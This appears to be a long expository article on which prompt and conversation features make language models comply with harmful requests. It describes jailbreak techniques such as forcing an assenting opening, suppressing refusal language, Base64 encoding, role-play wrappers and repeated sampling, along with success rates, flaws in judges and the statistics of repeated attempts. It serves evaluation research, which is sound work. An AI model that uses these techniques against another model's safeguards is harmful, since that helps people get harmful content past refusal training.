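# Which prompt and conversation features make language models fail to refuse harmful requests

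## Refusal training and the probability of compliance

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the large language models behind their public chat assistants to refuse requests for harmful content, such as help with a fraud or a weapon. A model complies if it supplies that content in full or in part. Trained models refuse most harmful requests that are plainly worded, but the probability of refusal varies with the phrasing of the request and with what came before it in the conversation. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to comply with a request it refuses when asked plainly. Researchers have been running experiments since 2023 to find out which features of jailbreaks make models comply.

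### How a chat model reads and answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, its only output is a probability for every token that could come next. The model receives a chat as one long sequence. Software joins the system message (standing directions from whoever runs the product, usually placed first), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies, and puts special marker tokens between them to show which is which. The format for this is called the chat template, and it can differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's model software, gives an example of two chat models that use different markers even though they were built on the same base model.

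Many chat templates end the prompt with tokens that mark the start of the assistant's reply. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. These tokens occupy the assistant-start position, the last part of the prompt the model processes before it generates a reply. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measure the model's internal activity there separately from its activity at the request, because a harmful request can register clearly at one position and weakly at the other.

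The model calculates the probability of each next token from the whole sequence so far. That includes a refusal from three messages back, a persona the user has described, and the part of the reply already written, so each new token changes the probabilities for the one after it.

How does the software pick a token? Under greedy decoding it takes the most probable one every time. Chat products usually sample instead, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw; at a high temperature, unlikely tokens come up more often. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this to define a probability of refusal for a prompt $x$:

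$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x)=\sum_{y\in S}P(y\mid x),\qquad P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $S$ is a fixed list of refusal phrases, $y$ is one of them, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before that. The formula covers only the listed phrases. One minus its value is not the probability of compliance, because a model can refuse in other words, and a reply with none of the listed phrases may be gibberish.

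A model that refuses a prompt under greedy decoding may not refuse the same prompt when its replies are sampled randomly. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took seven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and found the prompts that each one refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten replies to each of those prompts at a high temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still refusals, but for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was coherent and did not refuse. These are not rates of harmful compliance, because the test set also included harmless prompts that models sometimes refuse needlessly, and a reply can avoid refusing without containing anything dangerous.

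### Refusal as a trained tendency

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, so it can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Post-training then shapes one character, the assistant, and this is the stage where the model learns to refuse. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual post-training methods: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from a reward model fit to human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave.

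How a reply starts matters a good deal, because the training examples can be quite formulaic and models learn the formula. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives rules for rewriting the examples, under which the reply to a harmful request must open with a short, clear refusal and then explain it in at least two sentences. Howard and colleagues looked at 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 began with the same few words of apology.

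Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until refusals become probable after prompts that resemble the harmful ones in the training data. The model doesn't look up a rule when it refuses, and it keeps the ability to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which the company uses in some of its tests. Anthropic also found that, with the same weights, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai site when the system message contained safety instructions, both in single messages and in longer conversations.

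### Refusals by the model and blocks by other software

In a commercial product, a refusal can come from something other than the model. Many companies run classifiers, separate programs that label text as permitted or not, alongside the chat model. Some screen the user's message before it reaches the model. Others score the reply token by token as the model generates it, and can cut it off. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a documentation page for programmers, distinguishes these cases. A refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, a classifier's intervention carries a special stop code, and a message that fails the input checks produces an error.

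The same model can seem more or less likely to comply depending on the safeguards around it. Anthropic sells the same weights as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they differ in that Fable, the version for the general public, has strong extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, those safeguards redirected queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester who asked Fable 5 about malware might have received an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

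Careful studies record the model's refusals separately from blocks by a classifier. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) does so on the grounds that no turn of the conversation (one user message and the reply to it) can change a classifier block. When a study combines the two, its figures describe the whole product, including the classifier, and the model's own tendency to comply may be higher than they suggest.

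### What makes a feature a determinant

Write $r$ for the harmful request, $c$ for the context in which it stands, and $M$ for the model together with its sampling settings. The quantity of interest is

$$p(r,c,M)=\Pr(\text{compliance}\mid r,c,M),$$

the share of replies that would comply if one could draw a very large number of them from exactly this set-up. A feature of the context is a determinant if changing it, while $r$ stays fixed, changes $p$.

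Suppose a model complies with a certain direct request, with no framing and no earlier turns, in 2 of every 100 replies. Suppose also that putting a role-play wrapper (a persona, a scenario and some instructions) around the same words raises compliance to 30 in 100. The wrapper is then a determinant for that request and that model. It adds 28 percentage points and raises the odds of compliance from 2:98 to 30:70, so the odds ratio, which is the second divided by the first, is 21. If another model complies in 2 of 100 replies with or without the wrapper, the wrapper is not a determinant for that model.

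Holding the request fixed is easy when an experiment only adds something before or around it. It takes more judgement when the experiment rewrites the request, for instance by translating it, because the wording changes and only the requested content stays fixed. An experiment that asks for an explanation where the original asked for instructions is a borderline case under the definition, since full compliance would now provide something different.

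Researchers can't observe $p$ directly, so they estimate it from a finite number of replies. The estimate also depends on the judge, which is the person, word list or model that labels each reply. One reply per prompt gives very little information about a probability. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which studies models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, collected 25 replies to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, with five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers from each chain. A prompt counted as consistently refused only if at least 80% of its replies scored near the refusing end of the scale, and as consistently answered only if at least 80% scored near the other end. The comparison excluded every prompt in between. A single-reply test would have classified those prompts as refused or answered more or less by luck. *Concerns in Benchmarking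 Jailbreaks* (2026), which draws 100 replies to each of 50 unaltered requests, concludes that safety training may amount to "probabilistic suppression" of harmful replies without reliably preventing them.

### Two explanations from 2023

Later work on why context changes the probability of compliance keeps returning to an explanation from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper proposed two ways in which safety training fails and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were current models then but are now several generations old.

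"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one type of failure competing objectives. Developers train a single model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user might tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful opening. That instruction looks harmless, and models learn to follow harmless instructions. But a refusal would very rarely follow such an opening in the pretraining text. Once the model has written the opening, its training to predict text and its training to follow instructions both strongly favour answering, and together they can outweigh its training to refuse.

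If this is right, compliance should depend on what the instruction says and not merely on its presence. Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests that the developers' own testers had used. GPT-4 complied with 22% of them when told to begin its reply with words that implied assent, and with 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It complied with 25% when instructions ruled out the usual language of refusal, with none when those instructions were reversed, and with 3% when asked directly. These results fit the explanation, though with 32 requests the gap between 22% and 6% is only seven requests against two. Claude v1.3 complied with none of the requests under either opening, so the prescribed opening made no difference for that model.

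Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand forms of input in which it has never seen an example of refusal. They tested this with Base64, a standard way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% because it could not make sense of the encoding, and 91% of its replies were neither refusals nor answers. Both results fit the explanation. If it is right, compliance should peak where a model understands the form of the input but safety training has not covered it, and more such forms should appear as models become more capable.

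The two accounts also differ on remedies. Adding safety examples in a neglected form should fix mismatched generalisation for that form, but not for other neglected forms. Competing objectives should be harder to fix. Wei and colleagues trace that problem to the training objective, which in the published method behind GPT-4's predecessors explicitly rewards staying close to the pretrained model. They argue that neither more data nor a larger model would remove this conflict, and they expected that scale alone would not fix mismatched generalisation either.

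"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" classes role-play prompts mainly under competing objectives, but one of its own results doesn't fit that classification well. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play, complied with none of the role-play prompts. It also refused a harmless control question in the same format, so the extra training made it less useful. Because extra training stopped these prompts from working, the original problem looks more like a gap in what the training covered. Claude v1.3 still complied with every one of the 32 requests under at least one of the other methods.

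The difficulty is general. A long fictional scenario puts pressure on instruction-following, but it may also be a kind of text that safety training neglected, so either explanation can be made to fit after the fact. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) aims to test mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. But a combination adds pressure as well as novelty, so its success would not show which explanation is right. Wei and colleagues themselves claimed only indirect confirmation, since they could not inspect or retrain the commercial models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treated the two explanations as the prominent hypothesis, while describing the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood".

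### What each kind of evidence can establish

Distinguishing between the explanations requires several kinds of study. The most common kind reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or trials in which a judge finds compliance. This rate can show that refusal fails under a given prompt, but not which feature caused the failure, because a typical jailbreak changes many features at once. Sampling repeatedly from one unchanged prompt estimates the probability of compliance and shows how misleading a single refusal can be, but it doesn't identify the cause either.

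Controlled experiments can identify a cause, at least at the level of behaviour. In Jordan's design, the final request is worded identically in every condition, and only what precedes it differs: nothing, a larger version of the request, a harmless question on the same topic, or an unrelated request that the model is likely to refuse. Jordan runs each of 60 requests ten times per condition on each of nine models. Chowdhury and colleagues split a role-play wrapper into three pieces and test all eight combinations around an unchanged request, which also shows whether one piece works only when combined with another. The findings of such experiments apply to the requests and models tested and may not apply to others.

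Records of real conversations show what people type and how deployed models respond. But users choose their own wording, and someone who writes an elaborate scenario may also be asking for something milder, so a difference in compliance could come from the request rather than the scenario.

Researchers can also study what happens inside a model between the prompt and the reply. They may be able to predict which prompts will succeed by using a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, but this shows only an association. To test for a cause, they edit the activity and see whether the reply changes. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) did both on five open-weight models in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, and their probes often failed on types of jailbreak that were absent from the training data. Outsiders can seldom do this on the leading commercial models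 because the weights are not public.

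## How failed refusals are scored

An attack success rate is calculated from labels on the model's replies, so it depends on how those labels are assigned. Having people read every reply is slow, so most researchers label replies using a word list, a probability taken from the model itself, or a second model. All of these methods make mistakes, some large enough to reverse a comparison.

### Refusal word lists

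The simplest judge is a program that searches a reply for phrases that usually mark a refusal, such as apologies and statements of inability, and counts the reply as compliance if it finds none. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, scored 79 models with a list of 30 phrases, and also had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies to 493 of the prompts. Across the models, the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.86, so a phrase list can rank models in roughly the same order as a model judge. The correlation doesn't show that the rates themselves match, since it would be the same if one judge's rate were 20 points higher for every model. Helm and colleagues also counted provider blocks and empty replies as refusals, so their rates describe whole products rather than the models alone.

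Scoring replies by searching for refusal phrases can overstate or understate how often models comply. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which tests a method for making models safer as they generate text, compares a list of 22 phrases with a model judge. Models without post-training often produced incoherent or repetitive text that contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. The list counted this text as compliance, which put its results about 34 percentage points above the judge's on Llama-3.1-8B. The list also overstated compliance by missing polite refusals in unusual words, usually by 2 to 22 points but by more than 80 in one set-up. It understates compliance when a reply apologises and then supplies the harmful content, because it counts that reply as a refusal.

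### Probabilities of the first tokens

Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities can measure how likely the reply is to open with a refusal, without generating the reply. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) compare only the probabilities of the first token, because they make many edits to a model's internal activity and generating a full reply after each one would take too much computation.

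The shortcut works to the extent that refusals open alike. According to *SDialog* (2025), a description of a software toolkit, Llama-3 8B Instruct begins most of its refusals with "I". Its replies to harmless requests open in many ways, and even the likeliest first token, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26. A longer opening can be more specific. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses

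$$Y=\log P(\text{“I can't”}\mid x)$$

for a prompt $x$ on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This is a continuous number, so it can register a small shift in the tendency to refuse that a yes-or-no label would miss. The measure accounts for about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled prompts. As a way of telling refused prompts from answered ones it is mediocre: if one picks a prompt of each kind at random, the refused one has the higher value about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

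One problem is that the words that show whether a reply is a refusal come several tokens in. In examples that Howard and colleagues traced through a model, "sorry" was the third token and "cannot" or "don't" began at the seventh. An opening "I" could equally lead to an offer of help. Models also differ in how regular their refusals are. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tried to detect harmful queries from the probabilities of refusal tokens alone. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct the method flagged 94% of the harmful queries but also 46% of the harmless ones, and on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 it flagged 96% and 39%. The newer Qwen3-8B refuses in a more consistent pattern, although the list of refusal tokens was the same as for Qwen2. Even a measure that predicts the opening well can't show whether the rest of the reply contains anything harmful.

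### Model judges

A model judge reads the request and the reply and labels the reply. Some judges are classifiers that their developers trained for this one task. Others are general chat models with a written rubric. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested both kinds on 596 replies from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, each with labels from three people. Precision is the share of the replies a judge labels harmful that people also labelled harmful. Recall is the share of the harmful replies that the judge catches. These two figures, with the counts that Gao gives, also determine what success rate each judge would have reported for the same 596 replies:

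| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a rubric | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a rubric | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The three chat models are small and date from 2024, and Gao did not tune the rubric, so a current frontier model might do far better. But Qwen2.5-7B had a precision of 0.94, so a paper that used it and did not report recall would have looked sound.

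Some classifiers also misjudge nonsense. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) altered a Llama model's internal activity so strongly that its output became incoherent. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, often labelled this output unsafe, which would count as a successful jailbreak. The HarmBench classifier, whose prompt includes an instruction to screen out irrelevant output, did not have this problem.

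Refusal phrases can also lead a judge to label a harmful reply harmless. Gao took replies that each judge had correctly labelled harmful and added one sentence of refusal to the start, leaving the harmful text unchanged. The chat models used as judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts, though two of these rates are based on only 16 and 47 replies. The HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4% of its verdicts.

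Other dedicated classifiers do worse, and Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, trace the weakness to training data. In WildGuardMix, a public training set for safety classifiers, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". A classifier can fit this data by treating refusal language as a sign of safety. Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers by inserting refusal sentences into harmful replies, with neutral sentences as a control. For WildGuard-7B, trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three refusal sentences at the start of the reply reversed a correct verdict on 37.7% of the harmful replies. Neutral sentences did so on 0.7%. Two classifiers trained on a more varied set of safe replies changed their verdicts on about 5%, close to their control rates. The effect also occurs when the refusal comes at the end of the reply, where it made Llama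 Guard 3 1B reverse its verdict on 39% of the harmful replies in another test set.

WildGuard-7B caught 67% of the unaltered harmful replies. Adding one of the apologetic sentences lowered that by 38 points, to about 30%. A classifier with this weakness will make a model that tends to apologise and then answer look much safer than it is. The bias is harder to spot in experiments on prompt features. If a certain style of prompt made a model apologise more often before complying, the measured compliance rate would fall even though actual compliance had not changed, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the style protects against misuse.

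### Human raters and graded scales

Researchers check other judges against human raters, but human raters also need a scoring rule. The raters for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used five levels: an explicit refusal, a reply that seems to engage but avoids helping, partial help with heavy caveats, substantial help with reservations, and full compliance. Everything from partial help upwards counted as harmful. An empty agreement, which accepts the request but delivers nothing useful, would fall at the second level, whereas scoring by word list would count it as compliance. The raters scored willingness, not accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. This suits a study of refusal but would overstate the danger in a study of what people could do with the replies.

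Jordan counts a trial as compliance only if two judge models both label the reply "complied" rather than partial, refused or a request for clarification. Neither judge comes from the company whose model is under test. Partial help therefore raises the success rate under the five-level rule but not under Jordan's. Scales range from three levels, as in a large experiment on persuasion, to the nine types in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which distinguishes, for example, a refusal that redirects the user from one that answers only part of the request. With a finer scale, readers can decide for themselves which replies count as failed refusals, provided the counts are published.

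People usually agree on how to score a reply. Three experts who labelled 100 replies for *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reached 95% agreement. In a check on Gao's altered replies, two annotators disagreed on five of 80, and in two of those cases the opening refusal had misled an annotator as it had misled the models. In Jordan's study, one author labelled 100 replies without seeing the two judges' verdicts and agreed with them in 91% of the cases where the judges agreed with each other. Most of the disagreements were over replies that the judges called refusals and the author read as compliance.

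*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results for automated judges. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had scored as harmful, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were right little more than half the time. One of the four was the HarmBench classifier that was right about 90% of the time in Gao's test. On replies to unaltered requests, its accuracy was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma 27B.

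The difference probably comes mostly from how the replies were selected. The initial screening had already removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to label. The result shows that judges are poor at labelling the doubtful replies that a first judge has let through, which are the ones that make up a success count, but not that they are near chance over all replies. Using several judges only partly solves the problem, because on some behaviours the four judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the people.

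### Comparing two success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out when one success rate can tell us anything about another. Two conditions have to hold: the rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the judge must measure it without distorting the comparison. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful replies. Let TPR be the judge's true positive rate (the same thing as recall) and FPR its false positive rate, the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful. With one reply per request, the expected measured rate is

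$$E[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

If two models each comply with half of harmful requests and a judge is 80% accurate on both, their measured compliance rates can still differ. With a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on one model's replies, the measured rate is 46%. With rates of 0.90 and 0.30 on the other's, it is 60%. The judge's errors account for the entire 14-point gap. The same can happen between two prompt features tested on one model, so overall accuracy isn't enough to justify a comparison.

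Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the HarmBench classifier on Gao's data, where it lowers the measured rate from 53% to 44% and the true rate is 45%. But precision depends on how common harmful replies are. The classifier's false positive rate in that test was about 16%. With the same error rates, a model that truly complied 2% of the time would have a measured rate of about 18%, and the correction would lower it only to 15%. (The real error would probably be smaller, since plain refusals are easy to label.) Solving the equation above for $\alpha$ avoids this problem, but it requires estimates of TPR and FPR from similar replies. It also helps with judges that miss a lot of harm, where multiplying by precision makes the estimate worse.

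Comparisons can also mislead when the requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, which models had complied with between 31% and 52% of the time when asked directly. Some asked about topics such as the subscription models of adult websites. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. A high compliance rate on prompts like these is weak evidence of unsafe behaviour.

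Studies also differ in what they call a success. Some allow one try per request; others allow hundreds and count the request as a success if any of them works, which can produce a high rate from a small probability per try. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much such choices matter for five published methods that work over several turns. They ran each method on 159 HarmBench behaviours, first with up to 50 exchanges with the model and then with at most ten, few retries and no restarts. They scored the results with the method's own judge and again with a rule that three judges must all agree. For GPT-4o the success rates, in per cent, were:

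| Method | 50 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5 | 49.1 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 17.6 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 64.8 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 43.4 | 30.8 | 19.5 |

Crescendo ranks fourth in the first column and highest in the last. FITD's success rate falls 69 points under the stricter scoring and barely falls with the smaller budget, so most of its apparent success depended on a lenient judge. ActorBreaker's rate falls by more than half when it has fewer chances to restart. Crescendo's rate rises slightly with the smaller budget, but the difference is about eight of the 159 behaviours and may well be chance.

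Requiring three votes can lower a rate but not raise it, and some of the successes it removes may be real, so the last column is stricter but not necessarily more accurate. The table does show that a reader could not have worked out the final ranking from the rates in the first column, which are the kind that papers introducing new methods usually report.

### Attributing an effect to a feature

The direct request is the natural baseline for measuring a feature's effect, but adding an earlier turn also makes the conversation longer, introduces the topic earlier, and means the model may already have refused something. Matched controls separate these effects. Jordan used the same 60 large requests as openings whether the final request was a smaller version of the opening or unrelated to it. The models therefore refused the openings at nearly equal rates, within 1.7 points, so a difference in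 the final replies must come from how the two requests relate. Using a conversation that began with a harmless question as the baseline, instead of the direct request, would have changed the qualitative conclusion for five of the nine models.

A modest change in a model's tendency to refuse won't show on requests that it always refuses or always answers. Jordan put 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models and sampled four new replies to each refused prompt outside the most harmful group. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the refused prompts were "movable", meaning that the model both refused and answered them at least once. Restricting an experiment to such prompts makes it more sensitive, but the results then apply to borderline requests and may not extend to those that models always refuse.

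Some prompts selected this way qualify by luck. The movable prompts had a compliance rate of 42.3% in the replies used to select them and 23.1% in fresh replies to the same direct requests. A study that used the first figure as its baseline would have found a 19-point drop even without an intervention. Jordan measured the baseline again during the experiment.

Then there is the question of how much data a study really has. Ten replies to each of 60 requests make 600 labels, but replies to one request resemble one another. With $n$ requests and $m$ replies per request in each condition, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

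$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/m}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the spread of the true effect between requests and $\sigma_w$ is the noise from sampling replies. More replies per request shrink only the second term. For Claude Opus 5 in August 2026, going from one reply to ten on 60 requests narrowed Jordan's 95% interval from about ±13 points to ±9. Going from ten requests to 60, with ten replies each, narrowed it from ±19 to ±9.

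Jordan obtains these intervals with a cluster bootstrap. The computer draws 60 requests at random from the original 60, allowing repeats and keeping all the replies to a request together, and then calculates the effect. It does this 10,000 times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason, since paraphrases of one question are not independent. It cites an estimate that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such analyses, cites work in which standard errors that allowed for repeated sampling were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

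Comparing conditions on the same requests gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because variation in how readily a model answers each request cancels out. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and clustered standard errors and for choosing the sample size in advance. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), careful pairing and averaging let controlled experiments detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

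### Odds and odds ratios

Many studies report an effect as an odds ratio instead of a difference in percentage points. If the probability of compliance is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$. With $p_1$ for the prompt that has the feature and $p_0$ for the prompt without it,

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. An odds ratio of 3 raises compliance from 2% to about 6%, from 50% to 75%, or from 90% to about 96%, depending on the baseline rate. Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities, but when compliance rises from 50% to 75%, the odds triple while the probability grows by only half. Readers therefore need the baseline rate as well as the odds ratio to work out how often the model complies.

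Researchers use odds ratios largely because logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them for several features at once:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\cdots+\beta_kx_k.$$

Each $x_j$ records a feature, and $e^{\beta_j}$ is its odds ratio with the other features in the model held fixed. This adjustment can greatly change the odds ratio. Jordan found that when a refusal ended by offering something that covered the user's next, smaller request, the odds that this request succeeded were 5.3 times higher. After adjustment for the kind of content requested and whether the model had actually refused the larger request, the odds ratio fell to 1.27, a difference from 1 that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 52. Models may have made such offers more often when the requests were easier. Adjustment accounts only for recorded features, so an experiment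 that assigns the feature gives stronger evidence.

### A checklist for any reported success rate

- Look for the judge's precision and recall against human labels, on replies from the same models and prompt types.
- Find out how the scoring rule treats partial help, nonsense, blocked messages, and replies that refuse and then answer.
- Check how many tries each request received and whether a single success was enough.
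- Compare the rate with the direct request, under the same judge and the same number of tries.
- Read some of the requests, if the authors published them. Would a full answer actually be harmful?
- Count the distinct requests, not the replies, and see whether the error bars keep replies to one request together.
- For an odds ratio, find the baseline rate and the features that the analysis adjusted for.
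- Note the model version and the date, and whether separate classifiers were running.

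## The statistics of repeated attempts

A jailbreak can become more likely to work in two ways. The model may comply more often on each attempt, or the person may simply make more attempts. If each attempt gets compliance with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a success probability of $p=0.5$ per attempt and $k=100$ attempts, at least one success is practically certain. With $p=0.001$ and $k=100$, the probability is 0.095. When $p$ is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product of $p$ and $k$, so $p=0.002$ and $k=50$ also give 0.095. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which may not hold within one conversation, where earlier refusals remain in the model's context.

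The formula also applies to each request separately, so averaging $p$ over a test set before using it gives the wrong success rate. Suppose half the requests have $p=0.5$ and half have $p=0.001$. The average is about 0.25, and putting that into the formula makes success almost certain after 100 attempts. When the formula is applied to each request, nearly all of the first half succeed but only about a tenth of the second half do, so the attack success rate is about 55%.

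### The power law reported in 2024

Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that success over a whole test set rises in a regular way with the number of attempts. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. Writing $\text{ASR}_k$ for the share of requests that succeed at least once in $k$ attempts, they found for most models that

$$-\log \text{ASR}_k\approx a\,k^{-b}.$$

This is a power law, so each doubling of $k$ shrinks the left-hand side by the same proportion, and the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fitted constants for text requests. The last three columns below are calculated from those constants, not counted.

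| Model (2024) | $a$ | $b$ | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.637 | 0.492 | 2.6% | 69% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 3.639 | 0.395 | 2.6% | 55% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.436 | 0.312 | 3.2% | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.296 | 0.256 | 0.2% | 14% | 55% |

The two GPT models have the same success rate on one attempt and differ by 14 points after 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is slightly easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o on one attempt and harder after 100.

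The regularity is odd, because no single request behaves this way. For small $x$, $-\log(1-x)\approx x$, so for request $i$ with single-attempt probability $p_i$,

$$-\log\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]\approx(1-p_i)^k.$$

Every further attempt multiplies this by the same factor, $1-p_i$, so it declines exponentially, which is eventually much faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the 2024 data separately for each request and found the predicted exponential decline.

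The power law comes from averaging over requests with very different probabilities. Let $f(p)$ be the density of single-attempt probabilities across requests. The share of requests that have never succeeded after $k$ attempts is

$$F(k)=1-\text{ASR}_k=\int_0^1(1-p)^k f(p)\,dp,$$

and once this share is small, $-\log\text{ASR}_k\approx F(k)$. Now $(1-p)^k$ is close to 1 when $p$ is far below $1/k$ and close to 0 when $p$ is far above it. So $F(k)$ is roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/k$. After 100 attempts, the requests still standing are mostly those with $p$ under about 0.01, and after 10,000 they are mostly those under 0.0001. If the share of requests below a threshold falls by the same factor each time the threshold moves ten times closer to zero, then $F(k)$ falls by that same factor each time $k$ grows tenfold, which is a power law.

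The density must behave like $p^{b-1}$ near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for a power law with exponent $b$ and, under mild assumptions, necessary. If every request had the same $p$, the average would be exponential too. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 data, with success rising faster than any power law allows. Every request to that model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average down.

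Hughes and colleagues collected these data in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success, so the attempts were not strictly independent. This makes the estimates of $p$ for individual requests less precise than 10,000 attempts would suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues expect only a minor effect on their results, and the theorems don't depend on it.

### The Beta case

The Beta distribution is a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, and here the whole calculation can be done by hand. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the density

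$$f(p)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}\,p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the Gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers and satisfies $\Gamma(x+1)=x\,\Gamma(x)$. The fraction in front makes the density integrate to 1. Multiplying by $(1-p)^k$ only changes the second exponent, from $\beta-1$ to $\beta+k-1$, so the integral has the same form as before:

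$$F(k)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\alpha)\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}.$$

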